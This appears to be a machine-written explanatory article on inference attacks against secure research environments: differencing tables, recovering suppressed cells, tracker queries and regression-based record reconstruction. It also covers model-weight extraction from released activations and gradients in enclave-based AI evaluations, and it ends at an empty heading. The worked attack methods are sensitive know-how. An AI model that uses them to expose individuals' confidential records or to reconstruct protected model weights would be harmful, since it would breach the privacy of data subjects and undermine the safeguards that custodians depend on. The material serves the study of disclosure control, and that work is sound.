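# Differencing and Cumulative Inference Attacks on Released Research Outputs, and the Reconstruction of Model Weights

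## What leaves a secure research environment, and what stays secret

A secure research environment is a facility where approved people can analyze secret material but take away only checked results. Health services and statistical offices use such environments to let researchers study confidential records, and AI developers have begun to try the same arrangement with model weights, the learned numbers that determine what a neural network computes. However, someone can combine two individually harmless results to determine a value that neither discloses, and a large enough collection of results may allow an outsider to solve for the whole secret.

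### Bringing code to the data

One example is OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on the records of general practitioners in England. The Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind the platform, describes the process. A researcher writes the analysis on an ordinary computer, using dummy data that the platform generates at random, and submits the code as a job, meaning code that runs where the secret data is held and returns only its results. The platform runs the job on the real records automatically. The researcher looks at the resulting tables and graphs in a viewing tool called Airlock, still inside the secure environment, and requests the release of those worth taking out. At least two trained people check these by hand before anything leaves. By spring 2026, according to OpenSAFELY (2026), analysts at 30 organisations had used this one body of records for more than 200 projects,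 with over 100 published outputs.

*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) describes data enclaves, where vetted researchers work directly on detailed records but take out only summaries. It also describes validation servers, where researchers develop an analysis on synthetic data and the custodian runs it on the real data. The US Census Bureau has used a validation server for a survey of household income linked to tax records. In SafeInsights, an education project, the data holder reviews the code as well as the aggregated results (*A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, 2026).

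Many of these facilities organise their precautions under the Five Safes framework: safe people, projects, settings, data and outputs. The last of these includes output checking, the review of each result before it leaves to see whether it discloses the secret.

### Checks on a single result

*The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) describes the usual tests. The simplest is a threshold, the minimum number of records a released statistic must be based on. Textbooks use three because, when a total covers only two people, each can subtract their own value to find the other's. Most organisations set the threshold at 5 or 10 to leave a margin.

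A total can pass the threshold even if one person contributes most of it. Ritchie's example is mean earnings in a small village where one resident plays Premiership football. Dominance checks are meant to detect this, commonly by capping the share of a total that can come from its few largest contributors.

A regression fits a formula that predicts one variable from others. The corresponding test for regressions uses the residual degrees of freedom, which is the number of records minus the number of coefficients in the formula, and the usual minimum is 10. A formula with 12 coefficients fitted to 12 records will normally match every record exactly, so anyone who has the formula and knows a person's other characteristics can compute that person's outcome. With thousands of records and the same 12 coefficients, the formula can only describe a general tendency.

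Each of these tests concerns one result. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022) automate them in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, but acknowledge that their tool does not yet check for differencing across tables, which is what someone could learn by subtracting two releases based on almost the same records. Ritchie's guide also assumes that disclosure comes from poor statistics or honest mistakes. It relies on vetting people to stop deliberate attackers, partly because an output checker probably could not detect them. That is sensible for hospital records and trained academics, but it means that passing the standard checks is no evidence of safety against someone who carefully chooses a series of requests.

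### Every release is an equation

Suppose that a dataset holds the incomes of two people, $x$ and $y$, in thousands of pounds, and that the custodian releases their sum:

$$x + y = 70.$$

Infinitely many pairs fit: 30 and 40, 10 and 60, and so on. Now the custodian releases a second sum, in which the second person counts double, perhaps because a survey gives that person twice the weight:

$$x + 2y = 110.$$

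Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $y = 40$, and then $x = 30$. The two releases together determine both incomes, although neither release alone was enough to determine either one.

The second release added information because it was independent of the first. If the custodian had instead released $2x + 2y = 140$, an outsider would have learned nothing, because that equation follows from the first sum. The number of releases is therefore a poor guide to how much they disclose.

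No checker would pass a sum over two people, but the same algebra applies to groups of any size. Let the secret $s$ be a list of values. Each release is the result of a calculation on that list, $r_i = f_i(s)$, so anyone who knows the calculation and sees the result has an equation about $s$. The cumulative release, which is everything released so far about one secret, gives a system of such equations. If the calculations are all weighted sums and $s$ has $n$ values, $n$ independent releases determine $s$. Solving such a system for many or all of the values is called reconstruction.

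Fewer than $n$ equations can be enough to expose somebody. Subtracting a total over 999 people from a total over the same 999 and one more gives the extra person's income exactly, even though the two totals reveal little about most of the others. Outside knowledge helps too. If the first person in the example already knows that $x$ is 30, the first sum alone discloses $y$. Rounding weakens an equation by widening the set of possible answers from a line, for "exactly 70", to a band, for "about 70". Some releases also leave an ambiguity that no amount of precision removes. An outsider can deduce from $x + y = 70$ and $xy = 1200$ that the incomes are 30 and 40, but cannot tell whose is whose, because swapping the two people leaves both formulas unchanged. Neural networks have the same kind of ambiguity.

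### Model weights as the secret

In 2026 Google DeepMind and several outside organisations gave the weights of a commercial model the role that patient records have in OpenSAFELY. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes testing the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even the company operating the machine cannot read it. Both parties approve the code, and the enclave then runs it and releases the result. The developer's own announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), explains that the weights stay hidden from the outside testers while Google cannot see the testers' questions.

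The pilot collected the model's answers to prompts, but researchers often want more access than that. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses a scale of access from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). With black-box access, an evaluator sees only outputs. Grey-box access may add the probabilities behind those outputs and the chance to retrain the model on new examples. White-box access includes activations, gradients and the weights themselves. A secure research environment could in principle let a job use all of these without the weights leaving the environment. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) already runs researchers' code on large models that it hosts, so they can work with activations and gradients without having their own copy of the model. Anybody may download NDIF's models, so their weights don't need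 protecting, but the same kinds of jobs would be relevant to a secret model.

To see what such jobs might disclose, it helps to have a layer in front of one. A neural network is a chain of layers, and a basic layer, as Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define it, does two things. It multiplies its input $x$, a list of numbers, by a matrix $W$ and adds a list $b$:

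$$y = Wx + b.$$

The layer then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of $y$. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinearity between them, any number of layers would be equivalent to one. Training sets the numbers in $W$ and $b$. The numbers in $b$ are strictly called biases, but "the weights" of a model usually means both.

Here is a layer with two inputs and two neurons, one neuron for each row of $W$:

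$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first neuron computes $2 \cdot 3 - 1 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$ and the second computes $3 + 2 - 6 = -1$. The ReLU turns these into $(5, 0)$. This vector of intermediate values is called an activation, and it becomes the input of the next layer. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces one such vector for each position in the sequence. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

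A gradient is a rate of change. If the first input rises slightly from 3, the first activation rises by twice as much, and if the second input rises slightly, the activation falls by as much as that input rises. The gradient of the first activation with respect to the input is therefore $(2, -1)$, the first row of $W$. Its gradient with respect to the weights in that row is $(3, 2)$, the input. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights. A number called the loss measures how wrong the network's output is, and training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it.

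An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to change a model's behaviour while the base weights stay fixed. In the example, an adapter that only adds 0.5 to the $-1$ in the top row would raise the first activation from 5 to 6. For large matrices, an adapter is usually the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two factors of width 16 hold 131,072 numbers in total, compared with almost 16.8 million in the full matrix.

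Now suppose that the weights are secret and a job releases the activation $(5, 0)$ for the known input $(3, 2)$. The 5 is an equation about the first row:

$$3w_{11} + 2w_{12} + b_1 = 5.$$

This is a weighted sum of unknowns, of the same form as the sums of incomes, and an outsider with enough activations from varied inputs could solve for the row. From the 0, the outsider learns only that $3w_{21} + 2w_{22} + b_2$ is not positive.

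### Why the usual checks do not carry over

If one person in a group of 10,000 earned £50,000 more, the group's mean income would rise by £5. A good statistic about people barely depends on any one of them, and this is why output checking can work. The researcher wants the general pattern, the individual records must stay secret, and a threshold separates the two fairly well. Ritchie even says that disclosure is often a sign of poor statistics.

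A network computes every output from its weights, so there is no such gap between a model's behaviour and its weights. An honest researcher who learns how the model works therefore also learns something about the secret, and better research reveals more of it. A threshold would not help either. An activation in a layer with 4,096 inputs depends on 4,097 secret numbers, far more than any checker's minimum of 10, but it still gives an exact equation about them.

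A model's size helps protect its weights. Learning one patient's diagnosis is already a breach, whereas a single weight is worth next to nothing to a thief. Trask and colleagues write of frontier models "growing beyond trillions of parameters", and recovering all of those parameters would require a vast number of independent equations and a practical way to solve them. The danger to weights therefore lies almost entirely in the accumulation of information across many outputs, which single-output checks do not cover.

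### Recovering the weights or copying the behaviour

Someone who wants a model may not need its weights, because a functional copy may be enough. A functional copy is a different model trained to behave like the original, and its weights need not match. Parameter recovery means finding the original weights, up to changes that leave the computed function the same.

Inputs and outputs alone cannot distinguish between sets of weights that compute the same function. In the small layer above, doubling the first row of $W$ and its bias changes the first activation from 5 to 10, but halving the weights that the next layer applies to it restores the network's original output. Swapping the two neurons also leaves the output unchanged if the next layer's weights are swapped to match. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs can at best identify the family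 of equivalent networks to which the original belongs. For practical purposes, the attacker has then stolen the whole model, since any member of the family does everything the original does. Released activations can remove this ambiguity because they show the scale and order of the neurons directly.

A functional copy only has to match the original model's outputs, so a high test score does not show that the weights were recovered. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt two small artificial networks in 40 runs, and the copies agreed with the originals on between 98.9% and 99.9% of 5,000 fresh inputs. They had help that an ordinary attacker would lack, including access to gradients and hidden activations, and they still caution that such agreement does not identify the parameters. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks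 by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) report a similar result for single blocks taken out of language models. In four tests at the limited numerical precision that real systems use, the rebuilt block's median output error stayed below 5%, but no test reproduced every stored weight.

Security writing often treats stolen weights and distilled copies, which are made by training one model on another's answers, as the same problem. Hurel and colleagues, for instance, call both "model theft". Their example is a 2025 statement by OpenAI that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying. If so, DeepSeek used an interface open to customers, and no secure research environment would have prevented it. Activations, gradients and adapters differ because ordinary customers of a closed model seldom receive them, but a research job might.

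## How two safe tables expose one person

The simplest attack on a cumulative release needs only two averages. Ritchie's guide to output checking gives the example of a village of 16 people with mean earnings of £49,125. A researcher decides that the highest earner is an outlier, drops that person, and reports a mean of £32,400 for the other 15. Both groups pass a threshold of ten. But a mean multiplied by the number of people gives a total, so any reader can calculate

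$$16 \times 49{,}125 - 15 \times 32{,}400 = 786{,}000 - 486{,}000 = 300{,}000.$$

The missing villager earned £300,000. The researcher may have meant no harm, since reporting results with and without an outlier is ordinary good practice.

### Subtracting means and counts

Suppose that group $B$ lies wholly inside group $A$, that the groups have $n_A$ and $n_B$ members, and that their means are $m_A$ and $m_B$. The people who are in $A$ but not in $B$ then have a mean of

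$$\frac{n_A m_A - n_B m_B}{n_A - n_B}.$$

If $n_A - n_B = 1$, this is one person's value. If the difference is 2, each of the two people can work out the other's value.

Rounding helps more when the groups are larger. If the researcher had rounded both village means to the nearest £100, the same subtraction would give £299,600, with an error of at most £1,550. With groups of 10,000 and 9,999 people, the error could be as large as about £1 million in either direction, because the calculation multiplies each mean's rounding error by the size of its group.

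Exact counts have no such protection. If $c_A$ members of the larger group have some characteristic and $c_B$ members of the smaller group have it, then $c_A - c_B$ of the people in the gap have it, however large the groups are. With one person in the gap, the answer is 1 or 0, which means yes or no. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, gives a pair of tables for residents and homeowners. These are the rural columns, with the subtraction added:

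| Age | Residents | Homeowners | Implied non-homeowners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 55–59 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| 60–64 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 65+ | 14 | 11 | 3 |

No published number is below 11. Yet if the two tables also gave the number of people in each cell who claim a disability benefit, a reader could subtract those figures too and learn whether the one non-homeowner aged 50 to 54 claims it. A reader can also tell from the zero that every rural resident aged 60 to 64 owns a home.

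Other statistics can leak information in the same way. Ritchie's guide notes that if two groups differ by one person, their standard deviations and one of their means could disclose that person's value, given enough decimal places. The most common value in a dataset can also disclose it. In the guide's example, 50 people have green eyes and 50 have blue, and a researcher reports green as the most common colour. If one more person joins and the answer changes to blue, that person has blue eyes. The guide reasonably treats this case as too contrived to be worth a rule.

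### Complements, overlapping bands and outside knowledge

Sometimes one table is enough, because it implies another. If a cell says "83% white", then 17% are not white. An example table in Ritchie's 2022 paper shows 12 rural residents aged 50 to 54, of whom 92% are white. Only 11 out of 12 rounds to 92%, so exactly one resident is not white. A hurried checker could miss this because the table shows only 12 and 92, and neither is a small number. In any group of up to 100 people, a whole-number percentage determines the count, and larger groups only require more decimal places.

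Mismatched categories cause a similar problem. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) describes one table with age bands of 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and another with bands of 0 to 5 and 6 to 10. Subtracting the 0 to 4 count from the 0 to 5 count gives the number of five-year-olds. Subtracting the first table's total from the second's gives the number of ten-year-olds. Each band may hold hundreds of children in a town, but a small place may have only one five-year-old.

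Overlapping geographic areas create the same problem. A project described in the University of Leeds' *Statistical Disclosure Control* dealt with plans to publish Northern Ireland's 2001 census both for irregular small areas and for grid squares. Where a boundary of one kind runs just inside a boundary of the other, subtracting one count from the other isolates the people in between. The Government Analysis Function advises using the same areas and categories every time. That suits a statistical office with a fixed set of publications better than it suits researchers, who each want their own age bands.

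A reader's own knowledge can also take the place of the second table. Smith and Elliot (2008), in *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Tables of Counts*, reproduce a table in which a county has 30 benefit recipients, 28 of them Black and two of other races. Anyone who can identify those two people can subtract them and learn that all the other recipients are Black. Smith and Elliot point out that low counts make this easier, because an intruder needs to know fewer people to reduce a cell to zero. A checker could not detect this risk from a record of past releases.

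### Recovering suppressed cells

Custodians often blank out a cell that is too small or too sensitive, which statisticians call suppression. If the table keeps its totals, one blank in a row achieves nothing. Statistics Denmark's *SDC Tabular data, methods*, a set of training slides, has a table of figures for harps, organs, pianos and everything else in four regions. The harps figures for the four regions are 58, blank, 36 and 89, with a total of 230, so the blank must be 47. The usual remedy is secondary suppression, which means blanking further cells that are harmless in themselves:

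| Region | Harps | Organs | Pianos | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | blank | 92 | 800 | 1,021 |
| B | blank | 124 | blank | blank | 1,262 |
| C | blank | blank | 59 | 651 | 770 |
| D | 89 | 31 | blank | blank | 890 |
| Total | 230 | 250 | 336 | 3,127 | 3,943 |

Every row and column now has at least two blanks, so no single subtraction reveals a blank cell. According to the slides, this may still not be enough, and in this table it isn't. Regions A and C add up to 1,791, and their visible cells add up to 1,602. That leaves 189 for their four blanks, which are two harps cells and two organs cells. The two organs cells must sum to 95 for the organs column to reach its total of 250, so the two harps cells must sum to 94. The remaining harps cell is therefore $230 - 89 - 94 = 47$, as before. The other sensitive cell, pianos in region D, is safer. Its true value is 28, but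 the totals only show that it is between 0 and 185.

Researchers often recalculate the totals instead, so that they cover only the visible cells. This protects the table on its own, but not when it is compared with other tables. Ritchie's 2022 paper has an education table in which, among people aged 60 to 64, 36 have no degree, "<5" have a degree, and the adjusted total is 36. The residents table gives 40 people of that age, so four of them have degrees. The threshold here was 5. With a threshold of 15, the residents table would have lost its rural column and its total would have changed too, so comparing the tables would not have revealed the count. With a threshold of 3, the education table would have shown the 4 openly, so there would have been no suppressed count to uncover.

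The Honest Broker Service's *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026), which govern research on health and social care records in Northern Ireland, require researchers to check that nobody can calculate a small count from the totals, from another table in the same request, or from a table that the service has already cleared.

### Trackers

In the examples so far, someone happened to release figures for two groups that differ by one person. Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that a person who can choose the groups can nearly always arrange this. They studied databases that answer queries automatically. A user describes a group, and the system returns a count or a total unless the group has fewer than $k$ members. The system must also reject groups of more than $n - k$, where $n$ is the number of records, because otherwise a user could ask about everybody except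 the target and subtract the result from the figure for everybody.

The way round the rule is to pad the small group with other records and then remove the effect of the padding, as Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, put it in a 1983 survey. Let $C$ be a description that fits the target, and let $T$, the tracker, be a description that fits a medium-sized group, such as all the men. If $q$ stands for a count or a total, then

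$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or not } T) - q(\text{all}).$$

Everyone is either in $T$ or not in $T$, so the first two terms together include every record once and the members of $C$ a second time. Subtracting every record once leaves $C$.

Suppose that the database holds 1,000 people and refuses any group smaller than 200 or larger than 800. $T$ matches 480 people, and $C$ matches one person outside $T$. The group "$C$ or $T$" then has 481 members. The group "$C$ or not $T$" has 520, because the target is already among the 520 people outside $T$. The system answers both questions. It would refuse a question about all 1,000 people, but the user can get that figure by asking about $T$ and about everyone outside it, and adding 480 to 520. The result is

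$$481 + 520 - 1{,}000 = 1,$$

which confirms that the description fits exactly one person. Now the user asks for salary totals instead. Say that the people in $T$ earn £16,800,000 between them and everyone else earns £18,200,000. The total for "$C$ or $T$" comes back as £16,862,000, and the total for "$C$ or not $T$" is £18,200,000. Then

$$16{,}862{,}000 + 18{,}200{,}000 - 35{,}000{,}000 = 62{,}000,$$

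and the target earns £62,000. No answer along the way concerned fewer than 480 people.

The method always works if $T$ has between $2k$ and $n - 2k$ members, because adding or removing a group smaller than $k$ then keeps a question within the permitted range. A tracker of 480 people would defeat any minimum up to 240, almost a quarter of the database. Denning and colleagues also describe a version with two trackers that can work for minimums up to a third of the database. At that minimum, the system would refuse every question about less than a third or more than two thirds of the records, leaving little for an honest researcher to use.

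A tracker is easy to find without inside information. The same tracker works for every target in the database, although the user still needs a description that singles the target out. Denning and colleagues cite calculations by Schlörer that often more than 99% of the possible groups qualify as trackers if all the values of each category are equally common, so a user could find one by guessing.

A human checker who reads the request has an advantage over such a system. In the 1979 paper's example, the attacker asks about everybody who is male or is a female professor of computer science, which is a strange group to want to study. Denning and Schlorer also note that a control that examines a group's description can in principle catch more than one that examines only its size. But the usual threshold applies to size, and a checker who sees only the numbers 481 and 520 has no reason to object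 to either.

### Why facilities ask for ten

The threshold of three dates back to at least 1954. *Streamlining Statistical Disclosure Control Methods for Health Data Research Output* (Diack, 2019) quotes a US government publication from that year that describes withholding employment figures unless at least three companies contributed. The threshold protects contributors within a single total but offers no specific protection against differencing.

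Partly for that reason, many facilities now require higher minimum counts. The Honest Broker Service requires counts of at least 10, as does UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* page, which covers linked data from long-running population studies. The Department for Education's *DfE ONS statistical disclosure control policy* also sets a default of 10, though the data owner may allow a lower count if the researcher can justify it. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023) raised the platform's threshold to 7 and also required counts to be rounded, which obscures the exact difference between two tables.

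The argument for a higher threshold, that larger groups are less likely to differ by exactly one person, holds only above a certain group size. Suppose each person in the first table has an independent 5% chance of being missing from the second. The chance that exactly one person is missing is about 17% in a cell of 4, 32% in a cell of 10 and 38% in a cell of 20. It then falls, reaching 3% in a cell of 100. Raising the threshold always removes some comparisons, so it cannot increase the number of single people exposed by subtracting visible cells, but a threshold of ten can leave in place the cells most likely to expose someone.

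A threshold also cannot rule out a gap of one. Tables of 23 and 24 people differ by one just as tables of 3 and 4 do. In the full version of the residents and homeowners tables, the urban totals are 97 and 96. Ritchie's 2022 paper makes the general point that for every table there is another table that differs from it by a single record, and that to prove a table safe, a checker would need to know every other table that has been or will be produced from the data.

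Ritchie traces the choice of ten to a research laboratory at the UK Office for National Statistics, which raised its threshold from three to ten in 2003. The staff had run simulations, now lost, which suggested that differencing became very unlikely once the threshold was above five or six. They picked ten because one researcher already used it as a personal rule and other users found it acceptable in a straw poll. Other facilities then copied it.

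Ritchie tried to supply the missing evidence by simulating thousands of pairs of tables and applying thresholds from 3 to 30. For comparisons like the one between residents and homeowners, with 500 records, the share of runs that exposed no group of one or two people rose from 5% at a threshold of 3 to 33% at 10 and 52% at 30. However, a threshold of 30 always removed at least half the cells from the original tables. With 5,000 records, the share was 65% at both 3 and 10, presumably because almost every cell was already well above 10.

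The results look worse if the aim is to stop a reader from recovering any count below the facility's own threshold. With 5,000 records, the share of runs in which no such count could be recovered fell from 65% at a threshold of 3 to 31% at 10 and 20% at 30. The drop is partly a matter of definition, because recovering a count of 7 breaches a threshold of 10 but not a threshold of 3. Still, this measure is the relevant one for a facility that regards every count below 10 as confidential. Ritchie found no natural break at any threshold, and no evidence that 10 is better or worse than the alternatives.

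The results from three real datasets were more reassuring. Comparing subsets and row totals exposed no groups of one or two people at any threshold, although Ritchie used only a few broad categories, and finer ones would raise the risk. Complements were a bigger problem. They exposed nobody in the largest dataset, which had about 19,000 records, but in one with about 5,000 records, 13% of the implied cells held one or two people. In the simulations with 5,000 records, thresholds of 3, 10 and 15 worked equally badly against complements. Ritchie suggests that clearer guidance, or software that requires every category, might reduce this risk more than a higher threshold would.

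## How pairs of regressions expose one record

Output checkers treat regression coefficients more leniently than tables. In the 2023 guide to output checking, Ritchie classes them as "safe statistics", which normally need only a quick check. Ritchie had earlier published a formula for differencing regression coefficients, but writes in the guide that they "cannot be differenced because of the interdependencies".

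### Subtracting one regression from another

Suppose that a researcher fits a line $y = a + bx$ to $N$ records, then adds one more record, $(x_0, y_0)$, and fits the line again, getting $a_0$ and $b_0$. Ritchie (2011), in *Disclosure control for regression outputs*, a paper that first circulated in 2006, shows that a reader who knows $x_0$ and the original mean of $x$ can calculate $y_0$. A least-squares line with a constant always passes through the point of means, so $a + b\bar{x}$ is the mean of $y$. The subtraction that exposed the highest earner in the village then gives

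$$y_0 = (N+1)(a_0 + b_0\bar{x}_0) - N(a + b\bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}_0$ is the mean of $x$ after the addition.

Take the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5). The fitted line has $a = 1/3$ and $b = 1.5$. Adding (4, 10) changes these to $a_0 = -1.5$ and $b_0 = 2.6$, and the mean of $x$ rises from 2 to 2.5. The formula returns

$$4(-1.5 + 2.6 \times 2.5) - 3(1/3 + 1.5 \times 2) = 20 - 10 = 10.$$

A real checker would refuse both regressions for having too few residual degrees of freedom, but the algebra is the same for 3,000 records.

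Ritchie points out that the two means of $y$ would give the same answer without any regression. The coefficients alone give two equations in four unknowns ($x_0$, $y_0$, the sum of the original $x$ values and the sum of their squares), so the reader has to get two of the unknowns from elsewhere.

The reader needs less information if the only explanatory variable is a yes-or-no characteristic. The constant is then the mean outcome of the "no" group, and adding a person changes only the mean of that person's group. If the constant is the same in both regressions, the new person is almost certainly a "yes". The reader can then work out the person's outcome if the count of each group is also published.

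Ritchie finds that when a regression has several explanatory variables, a reader can solve for the outcomes of as many added records as there are coefficients. The reader generally needs to know the explanatory variables of everyone in the dataset, which Ritchie considers implausible.

### What the covariance matrix adds

Statistical software reports more than coefficients. *Data Dissemination and Disclosure Limitation in a World Without Microdata* (Gomatam, Karr and colleagues, 2004) assumes that a useful server would also release the covariance matrix of the coefficients, whose diagonal holds the squared standard errors. A reader who has this matrix for both regressions needs almost no outside knowledge to expose the record.

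To see why, let $X$ be the table of explanatory values, with a column of ones for the constant. Least squares finds the coefficients $\beta$ by solving $(X^\top X)\beta = X^\top y$. With one explanatory variable, the two known quantities are

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} N & \sum x \\ \sum x & \sum x^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top y = \begin{pmatrix} \sum y \\ \sum xy \end{pmatrix}.$$

The usual covariance matrix is $V = s^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$, where $s^2$ is the residual variance, a measure of how far the records lie from the line. A reader who has $V$ and $s^2$ can compute $X^\top X = s^2 V^{-1}$, then multiply it by the coefficients to get $X^\top y$.

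For the three points, the software would report $s^2 = 1/6$, and for the four points it would report $s^2 = 2.1$. The covariance matrices are

$$V = \frac{1}{36}\begin{pmatrix} 14 & -6 \\ -6 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 3.15 & -1.05 \\ -1.05 & 0.42 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Inverting each matrix, multiplying by its own $s^2$ and subtracting gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 10 \\ 10 & 30 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 6 & 14 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 4 & 16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

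The 1 is the number of added records, the 4 is the new record's $x$, and the 16 is its square. In general, the difference is $\mathbf{x}_0\mathbf{x}_0^\top$, where $\mathbf{x}_0$ is the new record's row of explanatory values, here (1, 4). Multiplying each run's $X^\top X$ by that run's coefficients gives (10, 23) for the first run and (20, 63) for the second. These differ by (10, 40), which is 10 times (1, 4), so the new record's outcome $y_0$ is 10.

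The reader has recovered the whole record knowing only that the second sample was the first with something added. With 30 explanatory variables, the same subtraction would reveal all 30 values, which might well be enough to recognise the person. If the output omits $s^2$, the reader can use the sample size $N$ instead, because the top left entry of $X^\top X$ must equal $N$.

If the covariance matrix is released, the difference between the runs is still a weighted sum, but the weights come from the two residual variances, and a reader who knows these can remove them. This is a reason to doubt Ritchie's conclusion, in *Operationalising 'safe statistics'*, that the release had "no meaningful impact" because the difference would still be weighted.

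One covariance matrix is enough if the reader has both sets of coefficients. Multiplying the change in the coefficients by the original $X^\top X$ gives

$$(X^\top X)(\beta_0 - \beta) = e_0\,\mathbf{x}_0,$$

where $e_0$ is the new record's distance from the second line. In the example the product is (1.1, 4.4). The first entry of $\mathbf{x}_0$ is always 1, so $e_0$ is 1.1 and $x_0$ is $4.4/1.1 = 4$. The second line predicts 8.9 at that point, and adding 1.1 gives 10.

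An approximate $X^\top X$ may also be enough, and for a large sample a reader could estimate one from another survey of the same population. If the reader puts the sum of $x$ at 6.15 instead of 6, and the sum of squares at 14.5 instead of 14, the calculation still returns roughly (3.7, 9.4). A developer who deletes a person's record and refits the model creates a similar pair of regressions. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack that reconstructs such deleted records, nearly perfectly for linear regression.

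Rounding is a bigger obstacle. For 10,000 people with a mean age of 50, the ages add up to 500,000, and a reader needs that sum to six or seven significant figures to work out the extra person's age to the nearest year. Using only one covariance matrix does not avoid the problem, because one record barely changes the coefficients of a large regression. A journal table with two or three decimal places will therefore usually protect the extra person, but a results file saved by the software, with around 16 digits, usually won't.

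From 2004, the UK Office for National Statistics asked researchers to withhold at least one coefficient. Ritchie's 2011 paper presents this rule as a complete protection, but the 2023 guide drops it as unnecessary. Researchers would often withhold the constant, but that would not have protected the record (4, 10) if they had also published the means of the original sample. The slope's standard error and the residual variance reveal the spread of $x$ in each run, and comparing the runs leaves only two candidates, (4, 10) and (0, −3.33). If $y$ is an income from employment, the second is impossible because $y$ cannot be negative.

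Refusing to release a regression may not keep it secret. Gomatam and colleagues show that a user can multiply the slope from a regression on one variable by that variable's sum of squares to get one entry in the table of cross-products. With an entry for every pair of variables, the user can calculate the refused regression exactly.

### Attacks that need only one regression

An attacker who can choose the variables may need only one regression. Gomatam and colleagues consider a server that fits the models users request and returns the results automatically. The attacker knows that the target is in the data and knows a characteristic that no other record has.

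The simplest attack adds an indicator, a variable that is 1 for the target and 0 for everyone else. With the four points above and an indicator for $x = 4$, the constant is 3.33, the mean outcome of the other three records, and the indicator's coefficient is 6.67. They add up to the target's exact outcome, 10, because the coefficient changes only the target's fitted value.

A server can block an indicator that singles out one record by requiring the indicator to be 1 for at least three records, as Gomatam and colleagues suggest. But they also describe an attack that uses two regressions, one with an indicator for everybody whose value is at or below the target's and the other with an indicator for everybody whose value is below it. The two groups differ by one person, so the minimum count doesn't prevent this attack. Their separate proposal to ban variables that split a continuous scale in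 two would stop it.

An attacker can also create an artificial leverage point, meaning a record so far from the others that it drags the fitted line towards itself. If the target has value $x_m$, the attacker uses the explanatory variable

$$z = \frac{1}{|x - x_m| + \varepsilon}$$

with a tiny $\varepsilon$. When $x$ is a number of employees and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the target gets a $z$ of 10,000, while nobody with a different number of employees gets more than 1. The line has to pass almost exactly through the target, so the predicted outcome is very close to the true one.

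Saturated models can disclose values directly. If all the explanatory variables are categorical and the model includes every combination of them, the coefficients are a table of means in another form, and a combination with only one member reveals that person's outcome. The 2023 guide describes an exam for output checkers in which the vast majority of candidates failed to notice that a regression of wages on sex, ethnicity and their interaction reproduces the mean wages of four groups.

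### A test on German businesses

Bleninger, Drechsler and Ronning (2011), in *Remote data access and the risk of disclosure from linear regression*, tested the indicator and leverage attacks on the IAB Establishment Panel, a yearly survey of German workplaces. They used the 2007 wave and kept the 12,814 establishments that reported turnover, which they treated as the secret. Each establishment served as the target in turn, and the attacker knew facts that are easy to find in public records. This table gives the share of targets that an indicator singled out:

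| What the attacker knows | All 12,814 | Largest 10% | Largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of employees | 3.4% | 33.5% | 96.9% |
| Number of employees within 2.5% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| The same, plus federal state | 2.3% | 18.6% | 68.2% |
| The same, plus legal form | 11.6% | 35.2% | 80.6% |
| The same, plus industry | 65.8% | 89.5% | 95.3% |

Whenever the indicator picked out a single establishment, the regression returned its turnover exactly. The leverage attack was almost as accurate but needed the exact number of employees. That number and the federal state together singled out 15.9% of all establishments and every one of the largest 1%.

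When a description fitted several establishments, the estimates could be useless. When the description was only the exact number of employees, the average error across the dataset was more than 13,000 times the true turnover. The attacker can usually tell whether a description matches only one record, because the mean of the indicator is then $1/n$. But the attacker can't tell from the regression whether the target took part in the survey, and if it didn't, the one match is some other business.

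Bleninger and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical agency can easily block both attacks once it knows about them, but they are less confident that anyone can list every such attack in advance. *Disclosure Risk from Factor Scores* (Drechsler, Ronning and Bleninger, 2014) identifies another. Factor analysis summarises many variables through a few underlying ones. Its main results look harmless, but software usually also returns a score for each record, which can reveal sensitive values.

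### Are regression coefficients safe?

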